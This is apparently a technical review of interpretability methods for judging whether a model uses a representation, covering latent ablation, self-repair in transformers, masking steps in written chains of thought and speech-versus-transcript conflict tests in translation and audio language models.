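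Aswal and colleagues argue that even if removing latents does no harm, the latents may have influenced the model while they were present, because the model may switch to another circuit when they are gone. To look for such influence, they identified the directions in the latents to which the loss was most sensitive. On ProsQA, deleting these directions did not lower accuracy. Amplifying them strongly, by factors of up to 100, changed more answers than amplifying the same number of random directions, both in Coconut and in its pause-token version.

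This shows that the later computation can respond to the latents, but it is weaker evidence that they influence answers in the intact run, where nothing amplifies them. A more direct test of that influence would be to swap latents of normal size between ProsQA problems and compare the full output distributions.

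## When a representation is used but can be masked without loss

A decoder can use a representation in every run and still answer just as well when that representation is masked, if another path supplies the same information. Finding no loss from masking then shows only that the representation is not necessary.

### Four small decoders

Suppose levels A and B each encode the correct answer as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and masking a level sets it to 0. A decoder computes a score from the two levels, answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative, and guesses if it is 0. The table gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the margin, which is the score multiplied by the correct answer.

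| Decoder | Intact | A masked | B masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only: sign of A | 100% (1) | 50% (0) | 100% (1) | 50% (0) |
| Equal: sign of A + B | 100% (2) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 50% (0) |
| Unequal: sign of 2A + B | 100% (3) | 100% (1) | 100% (2) | 50% (0) |
| Backup: sign of A, or of B if A is 0 | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 50% (0) |

The equal and unequal decoders keep full accuracy when either level is masked alone and fall to chance only when both are masked. But every mask reduces their margins, so a measure such as log-probability would show that both levels contribute and that the unequal decoder depends more on A.

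In the backup decoder, masking A or B alone changes neither the answer nor the margin, even though every answer comes from A when nothing is masked. Masking B gives the same results as in the A-only decoder, which never uses B. To discover how the backup decoder works, an experimenter would have to mask both levels, or give A a wrong value and see the answer change to match.

### Interactions and Shapley shares

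In joint masking, the experimenter masks several levels in the same run. Let d(M) be the loss from masking the set M. The *interaction* between A and B is

I(A, B) = d(A and B) − d(A) − d(B)

The interaction is positive if masking both levels lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from masking each alone, as when each level can replace the other. It is negative if the decoder needs both levels. For example, if either mask alone lowers accuracy from 100 to 50 percent and adding the other lowers it no further, the interaction is −50 points.

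*Shapley shares*, which come from game theory, divide the joint loss among the levels. A level's share is the extra loss from masking it when the levels are masked one after another, averaged over all possible orders. With two levels, A's share is ½ d(A) + ½ [d(A and B) − d(B)].

| Decoder | Interaction in accuracy | Interaction in margin | Shares of A and B in accuracy | Shares of A and B in margin |
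|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | 0 | 0 | 50 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Equal | 50 | 0 | 25 and 25 | 1 and 1 |
| Unequal | 50 | 0 | 25 and 25 | 2 and 1 |
| Backup | 50 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For the equal and unequal decoders, the interaction in accuracy comes only from the threshold. Each mask removes part of the margin, and accuracy does not fall until the whole margin is gone. Only the backup decoder treats B differently when A is missing, so the two masks interact in the margin only for that decoder. An experimenter looking for a backup should therefore compute the interaction on a continuous measure, such as the difference between the logits of the correct answer and its closest competitor.

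In the backup decoder, A and B get equal Shapley shares, although the intact decoder takes its answer from A alone. The shares average over combinations of masks that never occur in normal use, so they do not describe how the intact model works.

The main obstacle to joint masking is the number of runs it requires, each covering the whole test set. The table gives this number for six latent tokens, 24 encoder layers, and a written chain of thought with 144 sentences.

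| Method | Runs for n levels | n = 6 | n = 24 | n = 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level alone | n + 1 | 7 | 25 | 145 |
| Each level and each pair | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 22 | 301 | 10,441 |
| Exact Shapley shares | 2ⁿ | 64 | 16,777,216 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Each level with and without one chosen level | 2n | 12 | 48 | 288 |

Averaging over a random sample of orders makes Shapley shares affordable. With 24 levels, 200 orders take about 4,600 runs.

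The method in the last row suits an experimenter who already suspects which level does most of the work. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed it for attention heads. They choose a primary set S and measure how much each other component u affects the output twice, once with S in place and once with S removed. If z(M) is the output with M masked, the two effects are

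z(nothing) − z(u) and z(S) − z(S and u)

The difference between them equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, between u and the members of S, so the experimenter doesn't have to measure each interaction separately. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Level B is an example, since it is a dormant backup in the backup decoder but irrelevant in the A-only decoder.

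### Self-repair in language models

Real models contain something like the backup decoder. When GPT-2 small performs the name task, three attention heads called name movers contribute much of the signal for the correct name. The intact model's logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than its logit for the other name. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

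They tested whether their method could find the eight known backups among the 141 remaining heads. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60, and the best of the other methods that use only the intact model scored 0.67. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.94.

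A damaged model might be more sensitive to everything, so Gong and colleagues added a matched control. They generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and took the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal did. Removing these sets instead gave a score of only 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing. When they removed the name movers and held each head that their method had selected to its normal output, the margin fell sharply. These heads must therefore have changed their outputs to compensate.

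This kind of compensation is called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a Chinchilla-family language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention or MLP layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output from other prompts, using 15 alternatives.

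They compared two measures of a layer's importance, both based on the logit of the intact model's top answer. The *total effect* is the change in this logit when all later layers can respond to the replacement. The *direct effect* is the change when everything else stays as it was. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could compute the direct effect by converting the layer's own output into logits, with the final normalisation held fixed. The two are related by

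change in logit ≈ −(direct contribution of the layer) + self-repair

If a layer adds 1.0 to the logit for "baseball" but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.3, later layers have restored the other 0.7.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later ones. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss. For attention layer 23, the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation between prompts in how much later layers restored.

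Later layers compensated in two ways. When one attention layer was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less when an attention layer had stopped promoting that answer. The MLP layers accounted for more of the compensation as the replaced layer got deeper, and for almost all of it at layer 23.

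Because of self-repair, a small drop under masking can understate how much the intact model uses a level. An experimenter can measure self-repair by masking the level twice, once normally and once with all later components frozen at their outputs from the unmasked run. The difference between the two results is the self-repair. The frozen run captures only the level's direct contribution, because the frozen outputs still include the level's effect on later components.

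### Causes and size of self-repair

Dropout, which removes random units during training, cannot be the general cause of self-repair, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it and still self-repairs. The researchers who found GPT-2's backup heads had suggested dropout as an explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes damages components and so rewards models that can work without them, but they have no direct evidence for this.

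Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation, without any later component responding to the change. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division. If the length falls from 10 to 9, they all grow by 11 percent. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by removing a head and freezing everything after it except the normalisation factor, and found that it recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference.

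A later component can also look like a backup when part of its output normally lowers the answer's score. Suppose the score contains A, and a later component adds B − A. In the intact run, A equals B, so the component adds 0. With A masked, it adds B, so it appears to have switched on. Setting A to half its normal value distinguishes the two explanations. A component that responds only when A is missing would still add 0, whereas this one would add half as much as it does under full masking.

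Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a graded test of this kind on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge factual statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the model's total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and those for its false counterpart. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint, which carries no information about the verdict, and −1 for the counterpart's value. They then measured how much each later component r supported the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

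E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative slope γ_r is a *counterweight*: its support for the verdict rises as the neurons' signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that removing a component releases existing opposition rather than activating a backup. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

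The evidence for straight lines is good within the tested range. The proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere, because the components were selected for output weights that promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood, and the four larger models were tested on only one task.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that several mechanisms contribute to self-repair. After the ten attention heads most important for retrieving an answer were removed from GPT-2 XL, self-repair was 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, and other components added 0.51 by contributing more. That leaves 0.14, or about 14 percent, for normalisation, whereas Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined. The two studies don't necessarily disagree about counterweights. Some of the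 components behind the 0.51 may also respond linearly, which full removal alone cannot show.

Self-repair also varies with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the name task, self-repair for one name mover grew steadily and then changed abruptly. An experimenter therefore can't use a figure such as 70 percent from one model to correct the results for another.

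### Masking steps in a written chain of thought

Redundancy is especially likely in a written chain of thought, where an experimenter can mask individual sentences or steps. Reasoning models restate results, check them and state the answer more than once, so the text often contains several copies of the same information. Deleting one step and checking the answer would miss most of this redundancy, but other designs can detect more of it.

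| Design | What it can detect that deleting one step misses |
|---|---|
| Delete many steps together | Steps that can replace one another |
| Block attention to a step and compare later predictions | Later steps that depend on it, even if the answer stays the same |
| Let the model rewrite everything from that step on | The step's influence on what the model writes next |
| Alter the step with the earlier steps intact, then with them altered | A step that matters only when earlier ones are wrong |
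| Cut off the chain after each step and force an answer | The point by which the answer has formed |
| Insert a step from another problem, and do the same at nearby steps | Whether the content matters more at one kind of step than at others |

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, altered single reasoning steps in four ways while five models solved mathematics problems. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler of the same length, paraphrased it, or replaced its internal vectors with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected accuracy. The models usually failed these problems without any reasoning, so the chain as a whole mattered. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the chain, which lets the model recover the answer from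 other steps.

They first shortened the chain by removing steps that gave away the answer and cutting it off where it became sufficient. They then deleted steps cumulatively, keeping each deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was something the model might plausibly have written. On average, 18 to 31 percent of the steps in the shortened chain remained, and deleting any one of them would have violated at least one of these conditions. Many of the remaining steps were probably dispensable while the chain was whole.

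Deleting steps in random order left almost as few steps, 22 to 33 percent. This suggests that a chain contains more than one small sufficient set of steps. If two steps contain the same result, the order of deletion may determine which one is kept, so a step's importance depends on which other steps remain.

### Effects on later sentences

A step can affect later reasoning without changing the answer. To detect such effects, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied score masking to one sentence at a time, so that no later token could attend to it in any layer or head. They measured the KL divergence between the masked and intact runs' predictions for each later token, then averaged it over each later sentence. These averages show which sentences depend directly on which earlier ones. The study used 20 reasoning chains, averaging 144 sentences, that a 14-billion-parameter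 model wrote for ten problems it solved only some of the time.

They state that this test assumes that the predicted token probabilities reflect what a sentence means and that blocking attention does not push the model into abnormal behaviour. They therefore compared the map with a second method that needs neither assumption. They let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence, so that it wrote a replacement, and 100 times from just after it. From the first group they kept only the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two groups, either in the final answers or in how often a particular later sentence appears.

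The two methods agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since rewriting is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The correlation is still too weak for one method to replace the other. The methods may differ partly because blocking attention leaves the later text in place. If a later sentence repeats the masked result, the sentences after it can still get the result from that repetition, just as a decoder can get masked information from a reference prefix, whereas the repetition may never appear when the model rewrites the chain.

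The choice of method also changes which sentences seem important. Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, again 100 times. Calculations mattered most by this measure, but plans and moments of doubt or backtracking mattered most when the model was allowed to rewrite the rest of the chain. A calculation changes the answer the model would give at that point, but an earlier plan may already have determined that the model would perform it. If the model skips the calculation once, it can still do it a few sentences later.

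### Steps that matter only when earlier ones fail

A checking step that repeats a calculation resembles level B in the backup decoder. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a test that can find such steps. Let s be a step, C the steps before it, and y\* the answer the model gives after the full chain. They produce altered versions, s′ and C′, by making small random changes to the numbers, and force an answer immediately after the step. The two effects are

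N = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

S = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

N measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier steps are intact, and S measures whether it can produce the answer when they are wrong. The step's score is the average of the absolute values, (|N| + |S|)/2.

Suppose altering a checking step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.80 to 0.10 when they are wrong. The first drop, N, is 0.01 and the second, S, is 0.70, so the score, which is their average, is 0.355. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would miss the larger drop.

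Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored at most 0.005, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a further check on Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps together preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

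However, "decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. The model has to answer immediately, so the score doesn't measure a step's influence on later reasoning. A plan could get a low score and still determine the next twenty steps, as the results of Bogdan and colleagues suggest. Changing numbers is also a weak test of a step whose content is not numerical.

### Steps after the answer has formed

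Many reasoning steps come after the model could already have given its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after every sentence and forced the model to answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 43 to 68 percent of the text in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, and after only 13 to 23 percent in a Gemma model. The rest of the chain was not necessary for the answer, although it often contained apparent doubts and checks.

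Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text had any influence by altering some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. In one condition, they altered numbers after the boundary and kept the whole chain. In the other, they altered numbers up to the boundary and deleted everything after it.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged: altered after the boundary | Answer unchanged: altered up to the boundary |
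|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

They conclude that the steps after the boundary have little or no influence on the answer. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the model did not need those steps. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28 percent of the answers, even though the text up to the boundary was intact and sufficient by itself, so the later text did affect the answer in those cases.

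The comparison is also biased towards the text before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues left an intact copy of the decisive reasoning when they altered the later numbers, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed the later text that might have corrected the errors. Altering the earlier numbers while keeping the later text intact would show whether the later text can act as a backup.

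Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested similar steps in 1,733 chains by swapping their content. They estimated when the answer had formed by converting the model's internal vectors into word probabilities, and selected steps after which the probability of the correct answer hardly changed. They then replaced one such step with text of the same length from the same kind of step in another problem's chain. They left the rest of the chain in place and had the model give a short answer at the end. As controls, they made the same replacement one or two steps away and at a random step of another kind.

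| Step replaced | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer had formed | −0.002 | 0.78 |
| Neighbouring step | −0.020 | 0.013 |
| Random other step | −0.021 | 0.007 |

Unlike deletion, the swap leaves the chain's length unchanged. The controls show that the test can detect an effect, but the difference between the selected step and its neighbour was only 1.7 points (p = 0.039). Some of that difference may come from the donor text, which was the same kind of text as the selected step but perhaps not as its neighbour. The result for the selected steps is also less precise than it looks, since a p-value of 0.78 for a change of −0.002 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.5 points either way.

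Li and colleagues interpret the null result as evidence that models actively ignore these steps, but their results for individual benchmarks contradict this as a general claim. Replacing the selected steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking objects as people exchange them. Both changes were statistically significant, so the steps did influence the models' answers on these two benchmarks. The average was close to zero partly because effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

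## Setting two representations against each other: speech and transcript

When a decoder has access to two representations of the same content, an experimenter can make them disagree and see which one the output follows. If the speaker says "Paris" but the altered transcript contains "Berlin", a translation with "Berlin" shows that the decoder followed the transcript at that point. In this conflict test, the decoder always has both representations, with no gaps in either.

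### The four small decoders under conflict

Masking one level at a time left both the equal decoder, sign(A + B), and the unequal decoder, sign(2A + B), fully accurate. Giving the two levels opposite values shows the difference between the decoders. If A is +1 and B is −1, the equal decoder's score is 0, so it guesses, while the unequal decoder's score is 2 − 1 = 1, so it follows A every time.

| Decoder | Score with A = +1, B = −1 | Answers that follow A | Margin lost by reversing B |
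|---|---|---|---|
| A-only: sign of A | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Equal: sign of A + B | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| Unequal: sign of 2A + B | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| Backup: sign of A, or of B if A is 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

A decoder that follows one level may also use the other. The unequal decoder always follows A, but the lost margin shows that it uses B in every run. The backup decoder gives the same results as the A-only decoder, and only masking A reveals that it can use B.

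Disagreement between the levels may also be as abnormal for a decoder as a missing level. If A and B agree in every training example, sign(2A + B) and sign(A + 2B) always give the same answer there, so the training data doesn't determine which level the decoder follows when they disagree. Its choice may then be an accident of training that doesn't affect its answers in normal use. A large model might also detect the disagreement and process the input differently.

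Before running the test, the experimenter should check that the decoder can get the right answer from the speech alone and from the transcript alone. Otherwise, the decoder may follow one only because it cannot extract the answer from the other.

### Translation decoders that receive speech and text

The standard way to translate speech is a cascade, in which one model transcribes the recording and another translates the transcript. The translation model has no access to the recording, so it cannot correct a transcription error. Several designs since 2019 have tried to avoid this by giving the translation stage some access to the speech.

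*Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2019) starts from a two-stage model whose translation stage attends to the internal states of the decoder that transcribes the speech. These states depend on the characters already transcribed, so they pass transcription mistakes on to the translation stage. The attention-passing model instead passes on only the weighted averages of speech vectors that the transcribing decoder computes for each character. During training, Sperber and colleagues also replaced that decoder's whole state vector with zeros half the time before it predicted a character, which forced the averages to be informative. An extended version passes on both the averages and the states, and applies the same dropout to the states.

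They then changed the transcript and measured BLEU on Spanish telephone calls translated into English.

| Model | Correct transcript | Model's own transcript | Own transcript with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 58.15 | 32.45 | 25.67 |
| Two-stage | 56.60 | 34.36 | 28.81 |
| Attention-passing | 40.70 | 35.31 | 31.96 |
| Attention-passing, with states | 58.29 | 36.70 | 30.48 |

The noise lowered the attention-passing model's score by 3.35 points and that of the version with both inputs by 6.22, almost as much as the cascade's 6.78. Sperber and colleagues were surprised that the version with both inputs still depended on the transcript despite having access to the speech. The reason may be that dropout trains a model to handle missing states, which are easy to recognise as zeros, whereas a wrong transcript produces states that look normal.

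*Searchable Hidden Intermediates for End-to-End Models of Decomposable Sequence Tasks* (Dalmia, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant of its Multi-Decoder model whose translation decoder cross-attends to both the speech and the transcript representations. On development data from the same telephone corpus, adding attention to the speech raised BLEU from 52.7 to 54.6. Part of the benefit came on recordings that were hard to transcribe. Where 40 to 80 percent of the words were wrong, the version without speech attention did worse than a model that translated directly from speech, and adding speech attention narrowed the gap. But speech attention also raised BLEU from 64.9 to 66.6 when the model received the correct transcript, so recovery from transcription errors cannot explain all of the benefit. These results compare separately trained models, so they measure only the benefit of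 training with speech attention.

UnitY, a speech-to-speech translation system by Inaguma, Popuri and colleagues (2022), generates the translation as text, then uses a second decoder to generate units of sound. The second decoder attends only to representations computed from the text decoder's states. When Inaguma and colleagues added cross-attention to the source speech in two arrangements, the BLEU scores were 33.2 and 33.1, compared with 33.2 without it. They concluded that the text decoder's states already contained the acoustic information. However, they computed BLEU on a transcription of the output speech, so the scores would not reflect any improvement in tone of voice.

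### Fluent but wrong transcripts

*Listening or Reading?* tests whether a decoder with access to both the speech and the transcript behaves differently from a cascade. It uses versions of a 7-billion-parameter translation model that receives the recording as speech tokens, writes an English transcript and then translates it into one of six languages. The speech tokens normally stay in the context throughout, but removing them before the translation step makes the same model run as a cascade.

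The three versions differ in training. BASE's training examples always had a transcript between the speech and the translation. Only a quarter of DUAL's speech translation examples had one, and in the rest it translated directly from speech. NOISY was trained like BASE, but with partly wrong transcripts in a quarter of the examples.

To create the errors, the experimenters had a language model replace a run of words with a fluent but unrelated fragment of the same length. In one example, "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick". They replaced 2.5 to 30 percent of the words, inserted the result as the transcript and left the recording unchanged. They measured the loss in translation quality with xCOMET, a learned score that predicts human ratings of translations.

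As the share of wrong words in the transcript rose, BASE lost quality almost as fast when it had the speech as when it ran as a cascade. DUAL was slightly more robust. NOISY declined much more slowly and lost little even with 30 percent of the words replaced.

The experimenters also used value zeroing to estimate how much the speech, the transcript and the translation so far each contributed to the output positions, as shares that sum to about one. A separate test of prosody, the rhythm and emphasis of speech, used pairs of recordings with the same words but different emphasis, which require different translations. The score is the percentage of pairs in which each translation matches its own reference better than the other reference, with ties counting as half.

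| | BASE | DUAL | NOISY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech's share of the attribution | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.051 |
| Prosody score as a cascade | 15.33 | 15.37 | 15.42 |
| Prosody score with the speech | 16.62 | 16.67 | 17.65 |

The cascade is the matched control for prosody. Its translation step receives no acoustic information, so its score of about 15 presumably comes from ties and small differences between the two transcripts. Access to the speech added 1.3 points for BASE and DUAL and 2.2 for NOISY, so even the best version made little use of emphasis.

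Training with wrong transcripts did not harm ordinary translation. With the speech available, NOISY scored 87.84 on a standard test and BASE scored 86.72. DUAL scored highest, at 89.02, although it used the speech less than NOISY in all three other tests. A higher translation score therefore does not show that a decoder relies more on the speech.

### Normal use and fallback

NOISY resists wrong transcripts, even though the speech accounts for only about 5 percent of its attribution. Both results can hold if the decoder normally takes the content from the transcript and uses the speech when the transcript does not fit. Attribution then measures reliance in normal use, while the corruption test measures the ability to fall back on the speech. BASE and NOISY could produce nearly the same translation from the same correct transcript and still differ greatly when the transcript is wrong.

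Averaging can also hide a strong local effect. If the speech supplied half the contribution for one output token in ten and nothing for the others, its average share would be 0.05, about the same as in NOISY. Computing the share separately for the tokens that translate the replaced words would show whether the speech contributes more there.

The speech information might also reach the translation through the transcript's positions, which can attend to the speech tokens. Value zeroing would attribute that information to the transcript. To separate the two routes, an experimenter could block the translation's attention to the speech in one run and the transcript's attention to the speech in another.

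NOISY's robustness may also be narrower than it looks, because the experimenters created the errors in the same way for training and testing. The inserted fragments don't sound like the recording, which should make the conflict easy to detect. A speech recogniser's own mistakes often sound like the correct words, so they may be harder for a decoder to detect. Testing NOISY on such mistakes would show whether its robustness extends beyond inserted fragments.

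### Mismatched images in translation

Researchers had already tried similar tests in multimodal translation, where a model translates a sentence with the help of a picture. *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) describes a 2018 study by Elliott that gave such models features from unrelated images and found no significant loss in performance. *Vision Matters When It Should* (2021) cites a later experiment in which random noise sometimes gave similar results. This suggested that images had improved the models by acting as a regulariser during training, with little effect on the translations themselves.

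These models might have been unable to use images, or the sentences might have made the images unnecessary. *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020) provides evidence for the second explanation. Its systems begin translating before receiving the whole sentence. The experimenters reversed the order of the 1,000 test images so that each sentence was paired with the wrong one. BLEU fell considerably when the systems had received only a few source words, but hardly at all when they had the full sentence.

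A wrong image is usually a weaker test than a wrong transcript. A picture of a dog does not supply an alternative translation for a sentence about a train, so there is no specific output to expect if the decoder relies on the image. *Increasing Visual Awareness in Multimodal Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that one of its models loses more than 3 BLEU points when given wrong images, but the loss could come from the absence of the right image or from the misleading content of the wrong one.

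A better design uses an image to determine which of two specific translations is correct. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) pairs each possible translation of an ambiguous sentence with an image that fits it. If a sentence has two translations, a model that doesn't use the image must rank the same one first both times, so it is right exactly half the time. The prosody test uses the same logic, with emphasis in place of the image. Neither test requires the inputs to contradict each other, so abnormal disagreement between them cannot explain the result.

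### Speech language models

Recent speech language models answer questions about recordings and can receive text alongside them. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, built 57,602 conflicts in eight languages. Each pairs a real recording with a transcript that has one element changed, such as "three cats" to "five cats". The model is then asked about that element and given two possible answers. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard. As a control, Billa replaced the recording with a correct automatic transcript, so the conflict was between two texts.

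| Model | Accuracy with audio alone | Followed the wrong transcript | Followed the wrong text when both were text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | Not tested |

Mishearing the recording cannot explain most of the answers that followed the transcript. Gemini followed the transcript on 16.6 percent of the questions but got only 2.8 percent wrong from the recording alone. The control also rules out a general failure to follow the instruction, since both models tested with it nearly always chose the correct text.

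Ultravox's rate of almost 50 percent is ambiguous. The model may give both inputs similar weight and guess, like the equal decoder, or it may reliably follow the transcript on half of the items. Billa argues that the model is not confused, because training different parts of it on conflicts moved the rate in opposite directions, to 75.9 and 25.5 percent. But training could also change the rate of a model that had been guessing. The log-probabilities of the two answers would be more informative.

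Prompt wording also affected how often the model followed the transcript. On the English and Japanese items, Gemini followed it 19.0 percent of the time with the standard warning. The rate fell to 3.8 percent when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted, and rose to 33.0 percent when the model had to transcribe the recording first. A model's architecture therefore does not fix the weight it gives to each input.

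Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, tested whether the losing input was still available to the model. For each recording, they compared the log-probability of the answer supported by the audio with that of the answer supported by the text. They did this once with the conflicting text and once without it:

M = log p(audio answer) − log p(text answer)

Across four tasks, five models followed the text in 80.3 percent of conflicts. When Gao and colleagues removed only the text, the models gave the audio answer in 76.6 percent of the same cases. In 64.1 percent, M was positive without the text and negative with it, so the model could extract the answer from the audio but gave a different one when the text contradicted it. The pattern was weaker for emotion recognition, where accuracy without the text was only 48.9 percent. Many of those conflicts may have involved audio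 that the model could not interpret.

Gao and colleagues also copied internal vectors from the run without the text into the run with it. Copying the vector at the answer position restored the audio answer in 81 percent of the selected cases, while copying the vectors at the audio positions never did. They take the second result as evidence that perception was intact. In their example prompt, however, the recording comes before the text. Most language models let each position attend only to earlier ones. If this model does too, the audio vectors are identical in both runs, and copying them cannot change anything.

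Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, used score masking to trace how a false text claim about a speaker's voice, such as that a woman's voice belongs to a man, overrides the audio. In multiple-choice questions, Qwen2-Audio followed the claim 98 percent of the time. Blocking the answer position's attention to the claim in all 32 layers left this rate unchanged, presumably because the tokens of the question and answer options already carried information from the claim. In free generation, blocking every generated token's attention to the claim in layers 10 to 21 lowered the rate from 100 to 38 percent. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the answer format, but the two blocks also covered different positions and layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

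These results could have causes other than a preference for written input. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) puts the conflict within the recording by having a voice make a false claim about the other sounds. When asked about the order of the sounds, Step-Audio-2-mini was right 72.6 percent of the time without speech, 96.8 percent with a compatible claim and 7.5 percent with a false one. Words can therefore override other acoustic evidence even when they are spoken rather than written.

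### Tests without a contradiction

Speech models can also be compared with cascades on ordinary recordings. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) paired a speech recogniser with the language model inside each speech model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the comparison. On a task with four news topics, Ultravox and its matching cascade chose the same wrong topic in 96 percent of the cases where both were wrong. This suggests that both relied on much the same information, although Ultravox may still be able to use other information.

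Billa then edited Ultravox's internal vectors to delete directions that predict the transcript, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3 percent on all five tasks. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy on the news task by only 4.0 points. This supports the view that the model relies on its internal text, but losing that text may not explain the whole drop. Two of the tasks had only two possible answers, so a model that had lost only the content should still have scored about 50 percent on them. Scores near zero suggest that the model could no longer give valid answers. Billa applied the deletion at every step, including while the model was writing its answer, so it may have damaged the model's ability to produce text at all.

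In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) changed the voice but kept the words by replacing each recording with synthetic readings of its transcript, one in a female voice and one in a male voice. They then measured how much accuracy the original recording added. Because natural and synthetic speech differ in other ways, they also measured how much it helped to add the recording to a written transcript.

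| Type of question | 19 open models: over synthetic speech / over transcript | Gemini 3.1 Pro: over synthetic speech / over transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, emotion or setting | 9.8 / 8.0 points | 27.7 / 23.8 points |
| Stress, pitch and other patterns within the recording | 3.1 / 2.7 points | 26.4 / 22.6 points |

On questions that can usually be answered from the words alone, the original recording added at most 1.2 points on average, as expected if the measure isolates information beyond the words. Gemini's larger gains show that current speech models can make substantial use of the sound itself.

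Missing information does not fully explain the open models' small gains. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe identified the higher-pitched of two segments 97.9 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Peng and colleagues then added small components to the middle layers and trained them on questions about sound. Accuracy on patterns within the recording rose from 35.4 to 66.2 percent, and the gain over synthetic speech rose from 2.5 to 29.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from information in the original recording that a synthetic reading of the same words lacks.
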